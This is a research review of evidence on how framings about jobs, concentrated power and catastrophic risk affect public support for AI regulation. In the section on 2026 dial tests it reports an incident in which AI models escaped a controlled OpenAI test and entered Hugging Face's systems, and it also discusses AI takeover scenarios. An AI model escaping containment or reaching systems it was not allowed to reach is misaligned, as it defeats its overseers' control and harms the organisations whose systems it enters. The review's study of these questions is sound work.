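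ITIF's most serious charge is that the 75 per cent figure has no credible basis and is far from anything in mainstream economic research. It accuses Blue Rose of "optimizing disinformation". The slides give no source for the number. A test built around such a claim may overstate what an honest message could achieve, and a campaign that used it would give its opponents an easy rebuttal. Blue Rose does not appear to have replied publicly. ITIF accepts that economic insecurity is real and wants government to better help displaced workers find new jobs, which is close to what most of Blue Rose's respondents chose.

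### An experiment in three countries

A larger academic study, *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026), directly tested how economic messages affect policy views. The researchers surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. They registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards. Public funds from the Italian province of Bolzano supported the work.

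The researchers randomly assigned people to read one of three short statements by a fictitious politician, or no statement. In the pessimistic one, the politician said that automation and AI would bring fewer jobs, worse conditions and lower wages, with the benefits going to "tech tycoons", and promised to protect workers. In the optimistic one, the politician predicted higher productivity and new jobs and promised to promote the technology. The balanced one described both possibilities and included promises of both kinds of policy. Readers had to answer questions about the text correctly before continuing.

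All respondents then said whether politicians should intervene on automation and AI, and why. They also chose any policies they liked from a list of nine, and said whether they would sign one of three petitions that matched the statements. In the control group, 64 per cent wanted politicians to intervene and 45 per cent were willing to sign a petition. The table shows each statement's effect relative to the control group, in percentage points.

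| Statement | Wants politicians to intervene | Gives job losses as a reason | Willing to sign any petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | No significant change |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |

A three-paragraph warning about jobs and wages increased general demand for action from roughly 64 to 71 per cent, a respectable effect for so short a text. The increase in people citing job losses as a reason came mostly from those who had started out optimistic about technology, perhaps because people who were already worried had less room to become more so.

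The effect on particular policies was much less clear. The pessimistic and optimistic statements both made people slightly more favourable to redistribution, education and constraints on big tech, by similar amounts, so the argument about job losses can't have been the cause. Perhaps thinking about the subject at all made people select more policies. The main exception was a tax on firms that use robots, which had clearly more support after the pessimistic statement than after the optimistic one.

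The paper's subtitle is "Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential", but the fall in willingness to sign a petition came from the optimistic and balanced statements. The pessimistic statement about job losses neither raised nor lowered it, so a campaign that warned about jobs would have won more agreement and about the same number of volunteers. Among people over 65, the pessimistic statement raised willingness to sign the matching petition by 7.7 points, although few of them still had a job to lose. That fits the idea that people act out of concern for others, but the researchers looked at more than a dozen subgroups, so some differences like this will appear by chance.

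The petitions were real Change.org pages, linked at the end of the survey. About 3 per cent of the sample signed, compared with 43 per cent who had said they would. Of those who signed, 52 per cent chose the balanced petition, 36 per cent the pessimistic one and 12 per cent the optimistic one. The researchers could not match signatures to the statements people had read, so the experiment shows how the messages affected intentions but not how they affected signing.

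The pessimistic statement also mixed two structural harms, lost jobs and concentrated wealth, and included a politician's promise. The experiment therefore tests a short political speech about the economy and can't isolate the effect of mentioning jobs.

### Other experiments on job loss

Warnings that AI will take jobs soon did not significantly change views on safety nets in the experiment by Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang. In March 2024 they randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to a control group or to read a short text in which experts predicted that AI could replace workers from software engineers to nurses by 2026, 2030 or 2060. UC Merced's account of the effect on worry is inconsistent, with one passage reporting that the earlier dates made people slightly more worried and another that only the 2060 forecast raised worry significantly, perhaps because people found it more believable.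 If credibility was the reason, a claim like the one in Blue Rose's script could put some people off.

Messages about a person's own occupation have sometimes done better. Battiston and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which Massimo Anelli and co-authors showed workers videos of a language model doing the main task of their own job. The videos affected support for a tax on automation and for regulating AI, but not for ordinary redistribution. However, Golin and Rauh found in *The Impact of Fear of Automation* that telling American workers the probability of job loss in their occupation changed the levels of tax and government handouts they preferred.

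Other experiments have found little or no effect. Ladreit (2022), in *Automation and Public Policy Preferences*, showed Americans a story about automation and saw no increase in support for government intervention. Haslberger and colleagues cite work by Zhang in which information about automation risks, even when specific to people's own jobs, changed their beliefs but not their policy preferences. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) gave people in the United States and Germany scientific findings about automation and work. This reduced worry on average and moved policy views in opposite directions depending on people's prior beliefs. A campaign with an accurate message about jobs may therefore reduce worry among some of the people it hopes to mobilize.

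Economic messages may also be weaker when they are about AI than when they are about other threats. According to Battiston and colleagues, earlier research by Sophie Borwein and co-authors found that promises to protect workers won candidates less support when the threat was automation than when it was offshoring. This may be because voters can blame a foreign country or a trade deal for a factory closure, while many see new technology as progress. But most of these studies predate the current wave of AI agents, and people may take a forecast of job losses more seriously now than in 2022 or 2024.

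### Losing a job as a private problem

Another reason fear about jobs produces so little political demand may be that people think it is up to them to retrain, as many participants did in the focus groups that Trippenbach and colleagues describe. Change Research's survey *Where Americans Stand on AI and the Workforce* found that most voters who answered in their own words described some way forward, often through learning new skills. One Democratic woman compared AI to the Industrial Revolution and wrote that it was "all a matter of upskilling".

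Someone who sees losing a job as her own failure to keep up can be very worried about AI and still want nothing from Congress, because she may not connect the loss to laws on AI companies. Messages that urge people to prepare for change could make this worse by reinforcing the belief that preparing is each worker's own responsibility.

FrameWorks Institute's *Reframing Work Rebalancing Power* (2026), based on three years of research on work in general, recommends that communicators connect jobs to the wider economic system and to who holds power in it, instead of telling stories of individual success and failure. Applied to AI, "learn new skills before AI takes your job" would become "your employer decides whether AI replaces you or helps you, and the law gives you no say".

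Other evidence suggests that the habit is not universal. OPB's *Even as anxieties grow under Trump* (2026) describes focus groups of swing voters who disagreed about the parties but agreed that the government should intervene on AI. One of them named the loss of large numbers of jobs among his main fears. Kornbluh and Rodney (2026), in *Milken-Harris Poll*, report that 80 per cent of Americans want the government to start preparing workforce transition programmes now, while 68 per cent feel they are facing the change alone. People who feel alone don't necessarily think they ought to be. Many may retrain on their own because they expect no help, and would welcome it if a politician offered some.

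Kornbluh and Rodney mostly want to help workers adapt. They list free training at community colleges, wage insurance and advance notice of layoffs. A worker can support all of these and still believe that AI companies should develop whatever they like.

### The rules that economic messages reach

In the experiments, economic framings work best on broad questions, such as whether politicians should intervene, and on measures that make automation slower or more expensive. Haslberger and colleagues also cite a study by Aina Gallego and co-authors, in which information about technological risk raised support for slowing technological change but not for compensating workers. Support for redistribution, which seems the natural response to lost wages, has shifted less reliably.

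None of these experiments tested how a message about jobs affects support for frontier oversight. The study by Anelli and co-authors comes closest because it measured views on AI regulation, but a worker who wants AI regulated because it can do her job may have little interest in tests for dangerous capabilities. Battiston and colleagues included "stronger regulations on AI and social media" in their list, but defined these as protections for privacy and personal data and limits on face recognition. They then combined the answers with support for breaking up big tech companies.

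People who fear for jobs may well favour AI safety rules, but surveys that compare people with different views can't show that talking to them about jobs would make them more favourable. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), people chose between hypothetical sets of AI rules, and those who expected AI to affect them badly more strongly preferred putting safety ahead of innovation. Opinium surveyed the British public and workers in April 2026 for King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026). According to Think Digital Partners' *Fear outweighs optimism as Britons brace for AI-driven job disruption* (2026), around two-thirds backed tighter regulation of AI firms even if it slowed innovation, and majorities wanted government-backed retraining and taxes on companies that replace workers with AI.

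Engagious came closest to testing the campaign that advocates of safety rules have in mind. Its script began with jobs and other current problems and ended with measures for frontier oversight. Conservatives who heard it grudgingly accepted regulation, and were more receptive to specific measures than to "more regulation" in general. But every group heard about jobs together with the other problems, and none heard the proposals without that opening. In the first round, participants supported the measures whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks, so the proposals may have been popular enough to need little introduction.

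## The case for leading with concentrated power

A message about lost jobs can leave out who is responsible. "AI is taking your job," for example, doesn't mention anyone a legislator could call to a hearing. Blue Rose Research's populist script blames corporations, but mainly to introduce a promise of jobs and income. Other researchers and campaigners want to talk about power, meaning who controls AI and what they can do to everyone else.

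### Three meanings of "power"

People who warn about AI and concentrated power may mean market dominance, the use of AI by the powerful, or a seizure of control. Each suggests different rules.

Market dominance means that a few companies own most of the computing power, the best models and the route to customers. The usual complaints are high prices, poor choice and rivals that never get started. Rules to address these problems deal with competition and ownership, for example by breaking companies up, regulating them like utilities or building a public alternative.

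The use of AI by the powerful is a problem even when no company dominates the market. A police department, for example, may use AI to decide where to send patrols. If the system learned from old arrest records, it will send more officers to the neighbourhoods that police already watched most closely. This could happen even if a hundred competing firms sold the software. Rules that address this problem include audits, data rights and limits on surveillance.

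In a seizure of control, a small group uses very capable AI to take over a company's rivals, a government or a whole society. In *Study Report*, a study of public worries for the website Clearer Thinking, Travis M. asks readers to imagine one company commanding a billion AI workers, some as able as Einstein. Rulers have always needed many people to carry out their orders, and people can refuse. This danger calls for checks on the few organisations that hold the most capable models, so the case for addressing it is close to the case for frontier oversight and to the catastrophic-risk framing.

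A campaign can't always address all three concerns at once. Someone worried about market dominance may want more companies to build powerful models, while someone worried about a seizure of control may want fewer companies to build them, with closer oversight.

### From power to rules on companies

The main argument for leading with concentrated power starts from the FrameWorks Institute's finding that people look for "bad actors, not rigged systems". People who think this way may hear about an injured child and blame a careless parent, or hear about a deepfake and blame the person who made it. They will then want parental controls, online safety lessons or punishment for the culprit. A message about concentrated power starts with companies' decisions, so rules for companies are the obvious response.

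Stone (2026), in *The UK AI Compass*, makes a related argument about political strategy. Daniel Stone runs the research organisation Diffusion.Au and is not the Stone who co-wrote the Institute for Family Studies surveys. He thinks AI companies benefit when children's safety is the only politically acceptable subject for regulation. Age checks and content filters don't threaten their core business, whereas rules on copyright, worker protection and corporate accountability might. He would keep children's safety as one part of a wider agenda.

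The claim that only messages about power lead to rules on companies is too strong. The Institute for Family Studies survey found that most Americans want AI companies to be legally liable for harms to children, so they can already connect a child's injury to a company's responsibility. The habit of blaming "bad actors" is also not universal, since most of Blue Rose Research's respondents called the country rigged for the elite. However, a person can think the economy is rigged and still see a chatbot as a neutral tool. The FrameWorks Institute gives no figure for how many people reason this way about AI.

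### Tests of the "echo" and of other power messages

The FrameWorks Institute published its advice in March 2026 and its methods supplement in May, but the research is older. It says it ran three online survey experiments between July 2022 and March 2023, with 1,557, 2,931 and 3,379 American adults, or 7,867 in all. It also says that focus groups in August 2023 shaped the messages for these experiments, so at least one of these dates must be wrong. OpenAI released ChatGPT in the middle of the survey period, and most of today's arguments about AI came later. The messages were about bias, specifically how AI trained on unequal data can harm Black, Brown and low-income communities. None was about companion chatbots, mass unemployment or loss of control.

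In each wave, the researchers randomly assigned people to read a short message for at least 30 seconds or to go straight to the questions. They combined answers to related questions into scores from 0 to 100.

The best evidence for talking about power comes from a test of messages that used an echo as a metaphor for AI. One message said that AI echoes the biases of society. Another said that the powerful have lots of control and everyone else has little, and that AI echoes the interests of the powerful. Agreement that biased generative AI causes harm was 1.75 per cent higher with the first message than in the control group, which was not a statistically significant difference. With the second message it was 6.50 per cent higher, which was statistically significant.

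That is a modest effect on a belief, and the comparison is weaker than it looks. The institute doesn't publish the control group's score. If it was 60, a rise of 6.5 per cent would be about four points. The researchers also compared each message with the control group, not with the other messages, so they didn't test whether mentioning power made the difference. The third wave had 14 messages and several outcomes, enough comparisons that a few will look significant by chance. It also included a metaphor about "amplifying" bias, with and without a mention of power, but the institute hasn't published a comparison of the two.

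Much of the other advice rests on interviews and focus groups:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| People blame "bad actors, not rigged systems" | Research on public thinking that included interviews |
| The echo metaphor works when tied to power | Survey experiment: +6.50 per cent, against +1.75 for the echo alone |
| The "amplify" metaphor weakens the belief that AI is unbiased | Survey experiment: −3.99 per cent; also interviews |
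| Presenting AI as an issue of social power leads people to think of systemic solutions | Interviews before and after reading a message |
| Real examples of injustice turn conversation away from existential threats | Focus groups with 36 people |

The claim about systemic solutions matters most for campaigners. In August 2024, the researchers interviewed 50 people over Zoom, asking for their views before and after showing them messages. People who read about systems of power became more likely to suggest data transparency and better regulation of the industry. But the study had no control group, and one of the messages urged people to hold corporations accountable, so some participants may have repeated what they had just read.

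The FrameWorks Institute tested this more directly in the third wave of its surveys, where some people read that the American system is rigged for the wealthy or for big corporations, and that the public should hold them accountable for AI. The surveys also asked about policies, including independent audits of training data, a right to sue companies over harmful AI products and a federal commission to regulate AI. The institute prints results only where they support a recommendation, and it prints none for these messages. The messages may not have changed support for the policies, but the supplement doesn't show whether they did.

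Campaigners for frontier oversight would have another problem with this advice. The echo messages begin by telling people that AI has no awareness or consciousness. The FrameWorks Institute likes this opening partly because it seemed to reassure participants who had expected AI to "take over". That helps a campaign about biased policing software, but a campaign for tests on frontier models would be reassuring its audience about one of the dangers the tests are meant to catch.

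### What moves people on antitrust

The closest evidence on how arguments about corporate power affect support for actual rules comes from antitrust law, which restricts monopolies and anticompetitive mergers. *Partisan preferences for antitrust policy* (Brutger and Pond, 2025) reports two survey experiments conducted in the United States in the summer of 2020, with 3,539 and 5,475 people. Everyone read a short description of antitrust law, and some also read one argument about it. All then said whether the government should strengthen or weaken the law. In the first experiment, 59 per cent of the control group wanted to strengthen it.

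| Argument | Change in the share wanting stronger laws |
|---|---|
| Antitrust lowers prices | About 1 point, not significant |
| It lets small companies take part in the market | No significant change |
| It punishes successful companies | About −9 points |
| It gives everyone an equal chance to succeed | +4.9 points |
| It gives hard-working entrepreneurs a chance | +5.3 points |
| It reduces the chance that large companies control government policy | Weak effect overall; clearly positive among Democrats only |

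The last argument is the closest to a message about concentrated power. It won over Democrats, while Republicans moved slightly the other way, though their shift could be due to chance. The two arguments about fairness moved the public as a whole. An advocate who needs support from both parties might therefore do better to argue that a few companies are denying everyone else a fair chance than that they threaten democracy.

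The argument that antitrust punishes success had the largest effect, and it reduced support most among Republicans. Opponents of AI rules could easily adapt it. Brutger and Pond did not preregister their hypotheses, so the differences between parties deserve some caution, although they fit what the parties usually say about business.

A newer, pre-registered experiment used real companies. Perez-Truglia and Yusof (2026), in *Who Wants to Break Up Big Firms?*, randomly assigned each of 4,016 Americans to one of five cases, involving Google, Meta, Live Nation, Apple or the eyewear company Luxottica. After a short introduction to the case, some people received no further information. Others read about the company's market share, harm to consumers, unfair tactics, or a scandal unrelated to competition.

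People who read facts about market share, which ranged from 60 to 84 per cent, raised their estimate of the company's share by 6.8 percentage points on average. But this had little or no effect on their support for antitrust action, which surprised the experts whose forecasts the researchers had collected. People who read about harm to consumers became much more likely to side against the company, by 0.45 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers vary), and more supportive of remedies such as a break-up, by 0.28. Reading about unfair tactics had similar effects at first, of 0.48 and 0.33. A month later, only the information about consumer harm still had clear effects on both outcomes. It also did the most to raise support for stronger enforcement in general.

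The two studies seem to disagree about consumers. A message about lower prices had no effect in the 2020 study, while a message about harm to consumers had the largest effect in the 2026 study. But the messages were very different. Brutger and Pond gave people one abstract sentence about what some people argue the law does, while Perez-Truglia and Yusof gave them facts about what a named company had done. People may also react more strongly to a harm than to a benefit of the same size.

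Both studies suggest that fairness matters to people and that a company's size alone is not enough to persuade them. On this evidence, "Four companies control AI" would probably convince few people. "These companies used their control to overcharge you, or to shut out a safer rival" would have a better chance, if true. Personal and structural framings may therefore compete less than they seem to, because the most effective message about a powerful company may be about the people it hurt. However, antitrust is about competition, so the same arguments may not increase support for safety testing.

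### The British message test

Stone's report has the most quoted result in favour of talking about power. In December 2025, YouGov surveyed 2,911 British adults for Diffusion.Au and CPS Insights, with an effective sample of 2,774 after weighting. Philanthropic donors paid for the survey, and Stone says they had no say in the questions or findings. Respondents chose between reining in "the unchecked power of billionaires" and supporting business and engineers to drive growth; 63.5 per cent chose the first option and 27.1 per cent the second. A majority of voters for Reform UK, a right-wing populist party, also chose the first.

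Stone calls this the only framing he tested that unites Reform and Green voters. But the question, as he quotes it, doesn't mention AI. It also measures a preference between two options, not whether an argument about billionaires would change anyone's mind about AI rules. And 85 per cent of the same sample already wanted stronger laws to make AI safe, with support across all six groups he divides the public into, so there was little division on that question to overcome.

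Stone also ran a dial test as part of the survey, not in a focus group. Respondents heard five recorded messages in random order and afterwards gave each a considered rating out of 100. A message accusing American tech billionaires of taking artists' work scored highest, at 75.4. One calling for an independent AI regulator scored 72.7, one on protecting workers from global corporations scored 72.2, and one on innovation and growth scored lowest, at 67.1. None of the five was mainly about concentrated power.

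Stone concludes that messages succeed when they name who is responsible, a concrete harm and a remedy. The message about a regulator fits this only loosely, because the main actor it names is the regulator. Dial scores in every group rose by 11 to 18 points when the speaker proposed legal powers to test, audit and switch off unsafe AI systems. So a request for something close to frontier oversight did almost as well as an attack on billionaires. The test had no control group, so neither score shows how many people changed their minds.

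Stone's five focus groups, held in April 2026 with 48 people, suggest a possible reason why naming the powerful might help. He judged that 13 participants believed institutions could still act on AI, nine had given up, and 26 were in between. Those who talked about the rich and powerful, or about industry writing its own rules, mostly believed action was possible. Those who talked about AI itself, and machines outrunning people, tended to be resigned. Stone therefore advises campaigners to name the people responsible before describing the harm.

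Causation could run the other way, since people who believe the government can act may be quicker to ask who is stopping it. Stone also did the coding himself, using an AI model as a cross-check. A message about captured politicians might even increase resignation. In Stone's survey, 80 per cent distrusted the government's ability to control AI, and some focus group participants said the industry had written the government's policy. Telling such people that companies run the state gives them another reason to expect nothing from a new law. The FrameWorks Institute asked people whether they believed the government would pass laws to reduce bias in AI. That kind of question could settle this, but the institute published no results for it.

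### How many people worry about power

Many people worry about AI and power, but they seldom raise it first. When Stone asked respondents to explain AI to a friend, 7.5 per cent used language about power or hierarchy, far fewer than compared it with minds and bodies (23.8 per cent) or machines (21.9 per cent). Even the 7.5 per cent includes people who called AI a "junior helper". His conclusion that the public sees AI primarily as a question of power goes beyond these answers. When he asked directly, however, 68 per cent thought AI would mainly benefit the wealthiest households and corporations.

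The Clearer Thinking study measured concern about power and relationships on the same scale. In October 2025, Travis M. and his colleagues recruited 403 Americans through the organisation's own platform and asked how concerned they were about 16 possible harms, from 0 (not at all) to 4 (extremely). Misinformation ranked first, scams second, the use of AI for authoritarian control third, job losses fourth and concentration of power fifth. Inequality ranked 11th, superintelligence 13th and relationships with AI 15th, ahead of only the suffering of AI systems.

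This counts against leading with relationships, but the sample was small, and many items ranked next to each other scored too closely to separate. Every item except AI suffering averaged above 2 ("somewhat concerned"). The list left out harm to children, which was the strongest personal theme in other tests.

Conservatives in the study were somewhat less worried than progressives about inequality (a correlation of −0.22), but the study found no such link for worry about concentration of power or authoritarian control. Concern about who gains from AI may therefore appeal to more people across party lines if campaigners describe it as a concern about power. However, this finding is about worry, and Brutger and Pond found a partisan split when power was used as an argument for a law.

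Polls find large majorities against the power of technology companies. In a July 2026 YouGov survey of 1,275 American adults, reported in Axios' *Americans say large tech companies have too much power*, 71 per cent said big tech companies and their chief executives had too much power, and 2 per cent said they had too little. Sixty-eight per cent supported using existing antitrust laws against tech companies, 3 per cent were opposed, and more than a quarter had no clear view.

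The sponsor was the Little Tech Association, a new lobby of about 200 smaller technology companies whose largest funders include Y Combinator and Yelp. Its members would gain from antitrust action against their bigger rivals. One of its first acts was to urge the government not to ban access to Chinese open-source models. A campaign about market dominance can attract allies like these, who want more competition in AI and may have little interest in slowing its development.

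Older polling found similar views. In September 2023, Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Americans want Antimonopoly AI Regulations, Public AI Capacity* (2023) reported that 75 per cent of American adults thought big tech companies should not have so much power over AI, and 68 per cent supported breaking up the big AI companies. About half of the 1,006 respondents were asked the first question, and all were asked the second. Before asking, the policy centre, which favours such measures, told respondents that four companies dominated AI or described the case for a break-up.

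Distrust of power can also extend to the regulator. When the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator asked whether the government should hire its own AI experts or, because it was already too big, rely on contractors, 62 per cent overall chose government experts, but 56 per cent of Republicans chose contractors. In Stone's survey, 51 per cent opposed and 35 per cent supported a national digital identity scheme when the question warned that it would give officials and companies too much power to track people. But 78 per cent of the same British sample wanted the government to be able to investigate, audit and halt risky AI systems. People seem willing to give the state power over companies but not more power over themselves.

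### No test on an AI safety rule

No published study appears to have randomly assigned people to a message about concentrated power and measured its effect on support for an AI safety rule, such as testing before release or the power to block a model. The closest tests each lack at least one part of this design.

The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator gave each half of its sample a different argument for a public AI research hub. Support was 73 per cent among people told that big companies would limit competition and abuse their power, and 76 per cent among those told that the companies would put profit ahead of helping society. With about 500 people in each half, chance could easily produce a three-point gap. The two halves also saw different descriptions of the hub, and there was no control group that saw no argument.

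Stone did randomise one message about dependence on powerful outsiders. He asked a third of his sample how important it was for Britain to develop its own AI capabilities. Another third saw the same question with "rather than relying on technologies from the United States" added, and the rest saw it with "before China does". The share answering very or extremely important was 10 points higher with the American wording and 2 points higher with the Chinese wording than with the basic question. Mentioning a foreign power made the subject seem more urgent, but the policy was to build more AI.

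In the three-country experiment on economic messages, the pessimistic statement combined the claim that "tech tycoons" would take the benefits of AI with warnings about jobs and wages. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* had people choose between sets of rules that differed in whether government authorities or technology firms would write them. That measures whom people want in charge of regulation, but it doesn't test the effect of an argument.

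The warning that a small group could seize control has been tested even less. Campaigners usually put other things first, and Engagious's recommended script opens with current problems that do not include power. Yet of the arguments about concentrated power, this one leads most directly to frontier oversight. An experiment could measure support for mandatory safety tests among people shown this warning, a message about market dominance, or no message. It would cost no more than many of the polls that campaigners already commission.

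## The case for speaking directly about catastrophic risk

Frontier oversight exists mainly to reduce the risk of catastrophe, so a campaign for it could say that. Many campaigners who lead with children, jobs or power agree that the risk is real, but they leave it for later because they think it puts people off. Others consider this a serious mistake, because they think the public can handle the warning and that a campaign about another harm will win rules that do nothing to prevent catastrophe.

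### Who holds this view

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, and the advocacy group ControlAI are the firmest supporters of speaking directly about catastrophic risk. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and ControlAI briefs lawmakers in Britain, Canada and the United States. Both organisations want to stop companies from building superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses humans at almost everything. This goes further than frontier oversight, which would let companies continue under supervision.

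Soares, in *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, an online supplement to the book, argues against leading with job loss, bioterrorism or the water that data centres use. One of his reasons is honesty. A campaigner who privately thinks an issue is secondary will make arguments about it that sound slightly off, and listeners will decide that she is confused or hiding something. He also thinks that starting with these issues is probably unnecessary. He describes dinners at which people worried about AI cautiously brought up terrorists, and an elected official replied that he was much more afraid of AI systems that improve themselves and wipe out humanity. Soares adds that there may be too little time to lead people gradually from familiar problems to the main one.

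His remaining reason, which matters most for the choice of framing, is that rules suited to one harm may not address another. Suppose a story about a teenager's death persuades a legislator to write a law that requires age checks and a duty to direct suicidal users to help. A company could comply fully and still train a model that can help someone build a weapon. The law would cover products that the public uses, but a frontier model can be dangerous before release, while only the company's staff are working with it. Retraining schemes and wage insurance would do even less to address that danger.

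Miotti, Amadori and Alfour make a related argument for ControlAI in *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*. A country that banned the development of artificial superintelligence (ASI) would give up economic and military advantages, so its government would be under constant pressure to settle for half-measures. The group thinks only a public that understands the risk of extinction would hold governments to a full ban, because people who vaguely dislike AI would accept something weaker. ControlAI therefore talks to the public only about extinction, and it considers vague dislike of AI insufficient and sometimes harmful.

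This is a much better argument for a ban than for frontier oversight. A campaign about chatbots and teenagers seems unlikely to end in a treaty against superintelligence. But testing before release, audits and incident reports can address several harms, and Soares accepts that the issues overlap somewhat. Trippenbach and colleagues want campaigners to use personal stories to demand these measures. The dispute about messages is therefore partly about how much regulation is enough.

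The point about honesty applies only to campaigners who talk about jobs while privately thinking that jobs hardly matter. Someone who worries about both unemployment and loss of control can honestly open with either.

### What the meetings with lawmakers show

ControlAI's best evidence comes from politicians. Miotti and colleagues report more than 300 meetings with lawmakers, most of whom had never had anyone explain extinction risk to them. By the time of writing, 120 lawmakers had publicly supported the group's campaign statement. In Canada, a single employee with no previous policy experience briefed 89 lawmakers in about half a year, and the group credits this work with prompting several parliamentary hearings.

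Alfour, in *The Spectre Haunting the AI Safety Community*, says experts warned ControlAI that politicians would not be receptive to talk of extinction or binding regulation, and some recommended discussing "current issues" instead. The group went ahead and briefed more than 150 British lawmakers, and 112 of them supported its campaign.

*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, an assessment on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that eleven British MPs from Labour, the Conservatives and the Welsh party Plaid Cymru co-sponsored an amendment that would create binding powers over catastrophic AI risk. The House of Commons had not yet considered it when the assessment appeared. ControlAI had a mailing list of over 200,000 people, about a quarter of them in Britain. The British subscribers had sent more than 10,000 emails to lawmakers and journalists, which suggests that some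 members of the public will act on a warning about extinction.

These results refute the prediction that politicians would refuse to listen, but they are weaker evidence about what to tell voters. A lawmaker who accepts a meeting can ask questions and hears the argument for far longer than the thirty seconds a campaign gets with a voter. Signing a statement also requires little of her. Nobody briefed a comparable group of lawmakers on jobs or children, so it is unclear whether extinction was more or less persuasive than those subjects would have been.

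Evidence from public events has the same problem. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed 89 people before and after a talk about Soares's book at Harvard in March 2026. They asked how likely AI was to cause extinction or severe disempowerment, and how high a global priority the issue should be. But people who attend such a talk are already interested in the subject, and there was no comparison group, so the surveys can't show how the same argument would affect an ordinary voter.

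### Whether talk of extinction distracts from other harms

Another common criticism of extinction warnings is that they divert attention from harms AI is already causing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three experiments with 10,800 people and registered their hypotheses in advance. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, that May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

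The researchers randomly divided people into four groups. One read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Another read five about AI's present dangers, and a third read five about its benefits. The control group read none. For consistency, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how great their impact would be. The outcomes included catastrophic risks and immediate ones such as bias, misinformation and job losses. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the ratings relative to the control group. Because the researchers had registered 69 hypotheses, they corrected for the chance that some differences would look significant by luck. The last column gives the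 corrected results.

| What people rated | Experiment and scale | Effect | Significant after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing catastrophic risks | First, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Yes |
| | Third, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | Yes |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | No |
| AI's capability of causing immediate risks | First, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| | Third, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | No |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | No |
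| Likelihood of immediate risks | Second, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | No |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | No |
| Impact of immediate risks | Second, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | Only just missed |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | No |

Concern about catastrophe rose, and concern about immediate harms mostly rose slightly where it changed at all. The exception, a drop of 0.42 in the second experiment, would support the critics if it were real, but it did not reappear in the larger third experiment. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi says that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or.'"

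This suggests that a campaigner's plain warning about extinction is unlikely to make people care less about children or jobs, but the study doesn't show that the warning wins support for rules. Hoes and Gilardi also asked about a petition for responsible AI development in the first two experiments, and about AI policies in the second, but the article's main results cover only capability, likelihood and impact. The experiments all ran in the first half of 2024, when participants had seen much less of what AI systems can do than people have today.

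In the same study, every group rated immediate risks as more likely than catastrophic ones, and AI as more capable of causing them. People who favour leading with other harms sometimes cite this finding. But it is to be expected, since biased decisions and misinformation already happen, and even someone who expects a catastrophe in 2045 would have to call it unlikely within ten years. When Hoes and Gilardi asked how significant each outcome would be if it occurred, the two kinds of risk scored about the same. The ratings don't show which kind people most want the government to prevent.

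The finding that warnings about extinction leave other worries intact also doesn't show whether warnings about children or jobs make people more concerned about extinction.

### The dial tests of July and August 2026

Engagious began with the theory that an argument should first raise the problems people already worry about, use the credibility this earns to introduce catastrophic risk, and then ask for regulation. It tried this approach in focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, holding the first round on 28 and 29 July 2026 and the second on 13 and 20 August.

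The script therefore started with current problems such as jobs and harm to children. By the second round, it went on to a recent incident as an example of emerging problems. Next came three future dangers: people using AI to cause catastrophic harm, people using it to gain control over others, and AI itself threatening humans. The script ended with six proposals:

- The Department of Energy tests AI systems for risks.
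- AI companies must report worrying incidents.
- Companies must have a "kill switch" to turn off AI in a crisis.
- The United States tightens export controls on AI chips.
- States can pass AI safety laws if Congress does nothing.
- Citizens get more say over data centres.

In the first round, Engagious tried to make catastrophe believable by quoting AI company leaders Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei. Liberals found their warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The firm doesn't explain why in its summary, but one possible reason is that people don't trust a warning from someone who is still selling the product.

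The seriousness of a recent safety failure at OpenAI became clear between the rounds. McGill's *OpenAI safety test exposes gaps in AI governance* (2026) describes how, in July 2026, AI models escaped a controlled OpenAI test and got into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account of the incident and reports that the change had a "sizable persuasive effect". Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. They now took seriously dangers that had sounded like scaremongering in July.

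Participants responded by naming films and television programmes, including *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Engagious used a script acknowledging that the danger sounded like Hollywood, and thinks this gave people a familiar reference point. This evidence suggests the films may do less harm than Trippenbach and colleagues fear, as long as campaigners can point to something that has happened.

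The script's well-received line that AI is "dehumanizing" did a little better with liberals than with conservatives. Conservatives were more worried than liberals about China, and some conservative men feared that American rules would leave China free to do as it liked. Most of these men supported a binding international agreement, which ControlAI also demands. Liberals liked the specific proposals, but some doubted that companies would obey them or that the government would enforce them competently.

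Engagious also tested a "techno-optimistic" script of the kind an opponent of regulation might use, and it did badly. Participants did not believe its promises of rapid progress in health, food production and the economy, or its claims that AI would solve its own energy problem and be an "infinitely patient tutor" for children.

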